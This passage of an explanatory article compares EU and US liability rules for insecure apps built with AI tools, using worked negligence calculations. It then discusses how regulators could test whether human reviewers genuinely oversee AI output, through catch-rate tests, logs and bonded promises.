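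Even that proof may be easier than it sounds. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence. The directive also lets a court presume that a product was defective or caused the damage when technical complexity makes this too hard to prove, though the shop owner can try to rebut the presumption. The owner has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but this depends on the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, so an owner's ignorance of a well-known flaw wouldn't count.

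The customer might also claim against the app builder's vendor, arguing that the generated code was a defective component of the owner's app. No court has had a chance to decide this under the new directive. If the argument succeeded, the vendor couldn't rely on the liability cap in its contract with the owner, because the directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people.

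A leak of names and addresses isn't enough for a claim under the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. The portal's customers would instead rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The owner decides what the portal uses customers' data for, so the owner has to keep that data reasonably secure. The owner must compensate anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR, unless the owner can prove that they weren't responsible for the harm in any way. Not knowing how to check the portal's security would be a poor defence for an owner who could have hired a specialist.

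| EU law | Shop portal | Heater app | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply unless the app contains high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Owner must support AI literacy among staff who use the app builder | Same | Current form since 27 July 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably doesn't apply | Owner is the manufacturer | Most duties from 11 December 2027 |
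| Product Liability Directive | Applies only to injury, property damage or loss of data | Owner is liable for a fire that a defect causes | 9 December 2026 |
| GDPR | Owner must keep customers' data secure | Same, if the app handles personal data | Since 2018 |

The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement has been proposed. A victim whose loss isn't covered by the other laws, such as a business that loses sales because of a supplier's flawed software, has to rely on contract or prove fault under national law.

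### What happens in the United States

The United States has no general product cybersecurity law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Kemper describes a mix of industry-specific rules and ordinary liability, which hasn't been as effective against insecure software as some hoped.

The contract between the shop owner and the vendor will usually decide which of them pays, and it can leave the owner with almost the whole loss. The portal's customers never agreed to the vendor's terms, so a liability cap in those terms doesn't automatically bind them. But they still need a legal basis for a claim, and the most likely one is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

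American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The formula assumes the precaution works. If a review catches only a share h of the flaws, its value is h × P × L.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an undetected flaw will cause a $20,000 loss, so the expected loss is $2,000. If the owner could spot 2% of such flaws by reading the code, that would reduce the expected loss by $40, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to spend days on it. A specialist who charges $1,000 and catches 80% would reduce it by $1,600. On these figures, the owner was negligent to publish without hiring a specialist, but not for missing the flaw. If a $50 automatic audit had already halved the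 risk, a specialist would reduce the expected loss by only another $800, less than the fee, so the owner could reasonably have stopped after the audit.

A court is unlikely to be this precise. It would generally judge the owner by the standard of a reasonable person and make no allowance for inexperience. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so some victims of a leak could not recover them. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses whose poor security is unfair to consumers or contradicts what they promised.

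Claims against the makers of AI systems are at an early stage. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The case concerned a teenager's death, not insecure code. Lawyers could cite it to argue that an AI tool for building apps is a product too, but it doesn't settle whether the tool's vendor is liable for a flaw in an application that a customer built with it.

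### Can anyone enforce a competence requirement?

A regulator can easily check that a company has named a reviewer and sent them on a course. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that such records are a poor guide to whether the person can oversee the system, because this ability doesn't show in the output. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians, all with professional qualifications that a company could put on record, diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

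Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an organization can formally keep human oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinize what its AI systems recommend. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens. They suggest, among other measures, having reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. That would be harder to do without thinking than clicking a button, though a reviewer could ask a chatbot to write the justification.

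Kemper calls a similar problem "vibe compliance". A coding agent can write a plausible risk assessment and test report for the heater app, and the owner can file both without understanding either. She concludes that only manual review leads to secure software. Her conclusion now seems too strong, given how well AI auditors did in the study by Deng and colleagues. An automatic audit that someone else can repeat is better evidence of security than a signature from someone who can't read the code.

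Measured catch rates would be much better evidence of competence than a certificate. Someone other than the employer should choose the flaws planted in the test, and the test would need many of them. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 70% of flaws. In a test with 20 flaws, the reviewer would have to catch 18. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would pass only about one time in five. The test would need roughly 120 flaws for that reviewer to pass four times in five.

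A large company could do this for a few specialists who review code all year, but nobody will do it for the shop owner. An app builder's vendor could instead give 120 customers one flawed application each and record how many refuse to publish it. The result would show whether the vendor has good reason to count its customers' reviews as a safeguard, though not whether any particular owner is competent. Anthropic ran a similar experiment with approval prompts, and the results gave it little basis for describing a typical user's approval as strong protection.

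Gaube and colleagues think people should judge oversight by how much harm it prevents in normal use, which a test can't measure. They describe oversight as the work of several people. One may check individual outputs while another looks for patterns over weeks and a third enforces the rules. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires organizations to keep logs for at least six months. An investigator could use these logs to compare what an overseer allowed with what later went wrong, and to see whether the same flaw got past several people. If it did, retraining or punishing one of them would probably achieve little.

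Bauer suggests another kind of evidence. A reviewer can promise to pay if the review fails, which is a costly promise for someone who can't do the job. The payment has to allow for the chance that the client can't prove the failure. If v is the client's loss and θ is the probability of proving the failure, the promised payment L must satisfy:

L ≥ v / θ

If a shop owner lost $20,000 and had a 50% chance of proof, a specialist would have to promise the owner at least $40,000. In Bauer's model, proof becomes harder when the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it. If the chance of proof fell to 30%, the specialist would have to promise about $67,000.

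This is a theoretical model, and courts might not enforce such a promise. American courts generally limit agreed damages to reasonable compensation for the loss. English courts can enforce larger sums if the payment protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the ability to oversee an AI system as such an interest. The reviewer also has to be able to pay. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026, and the shop owner would learn very little from a $40,000 promise made by a freelancer with neither insurance nor savings.
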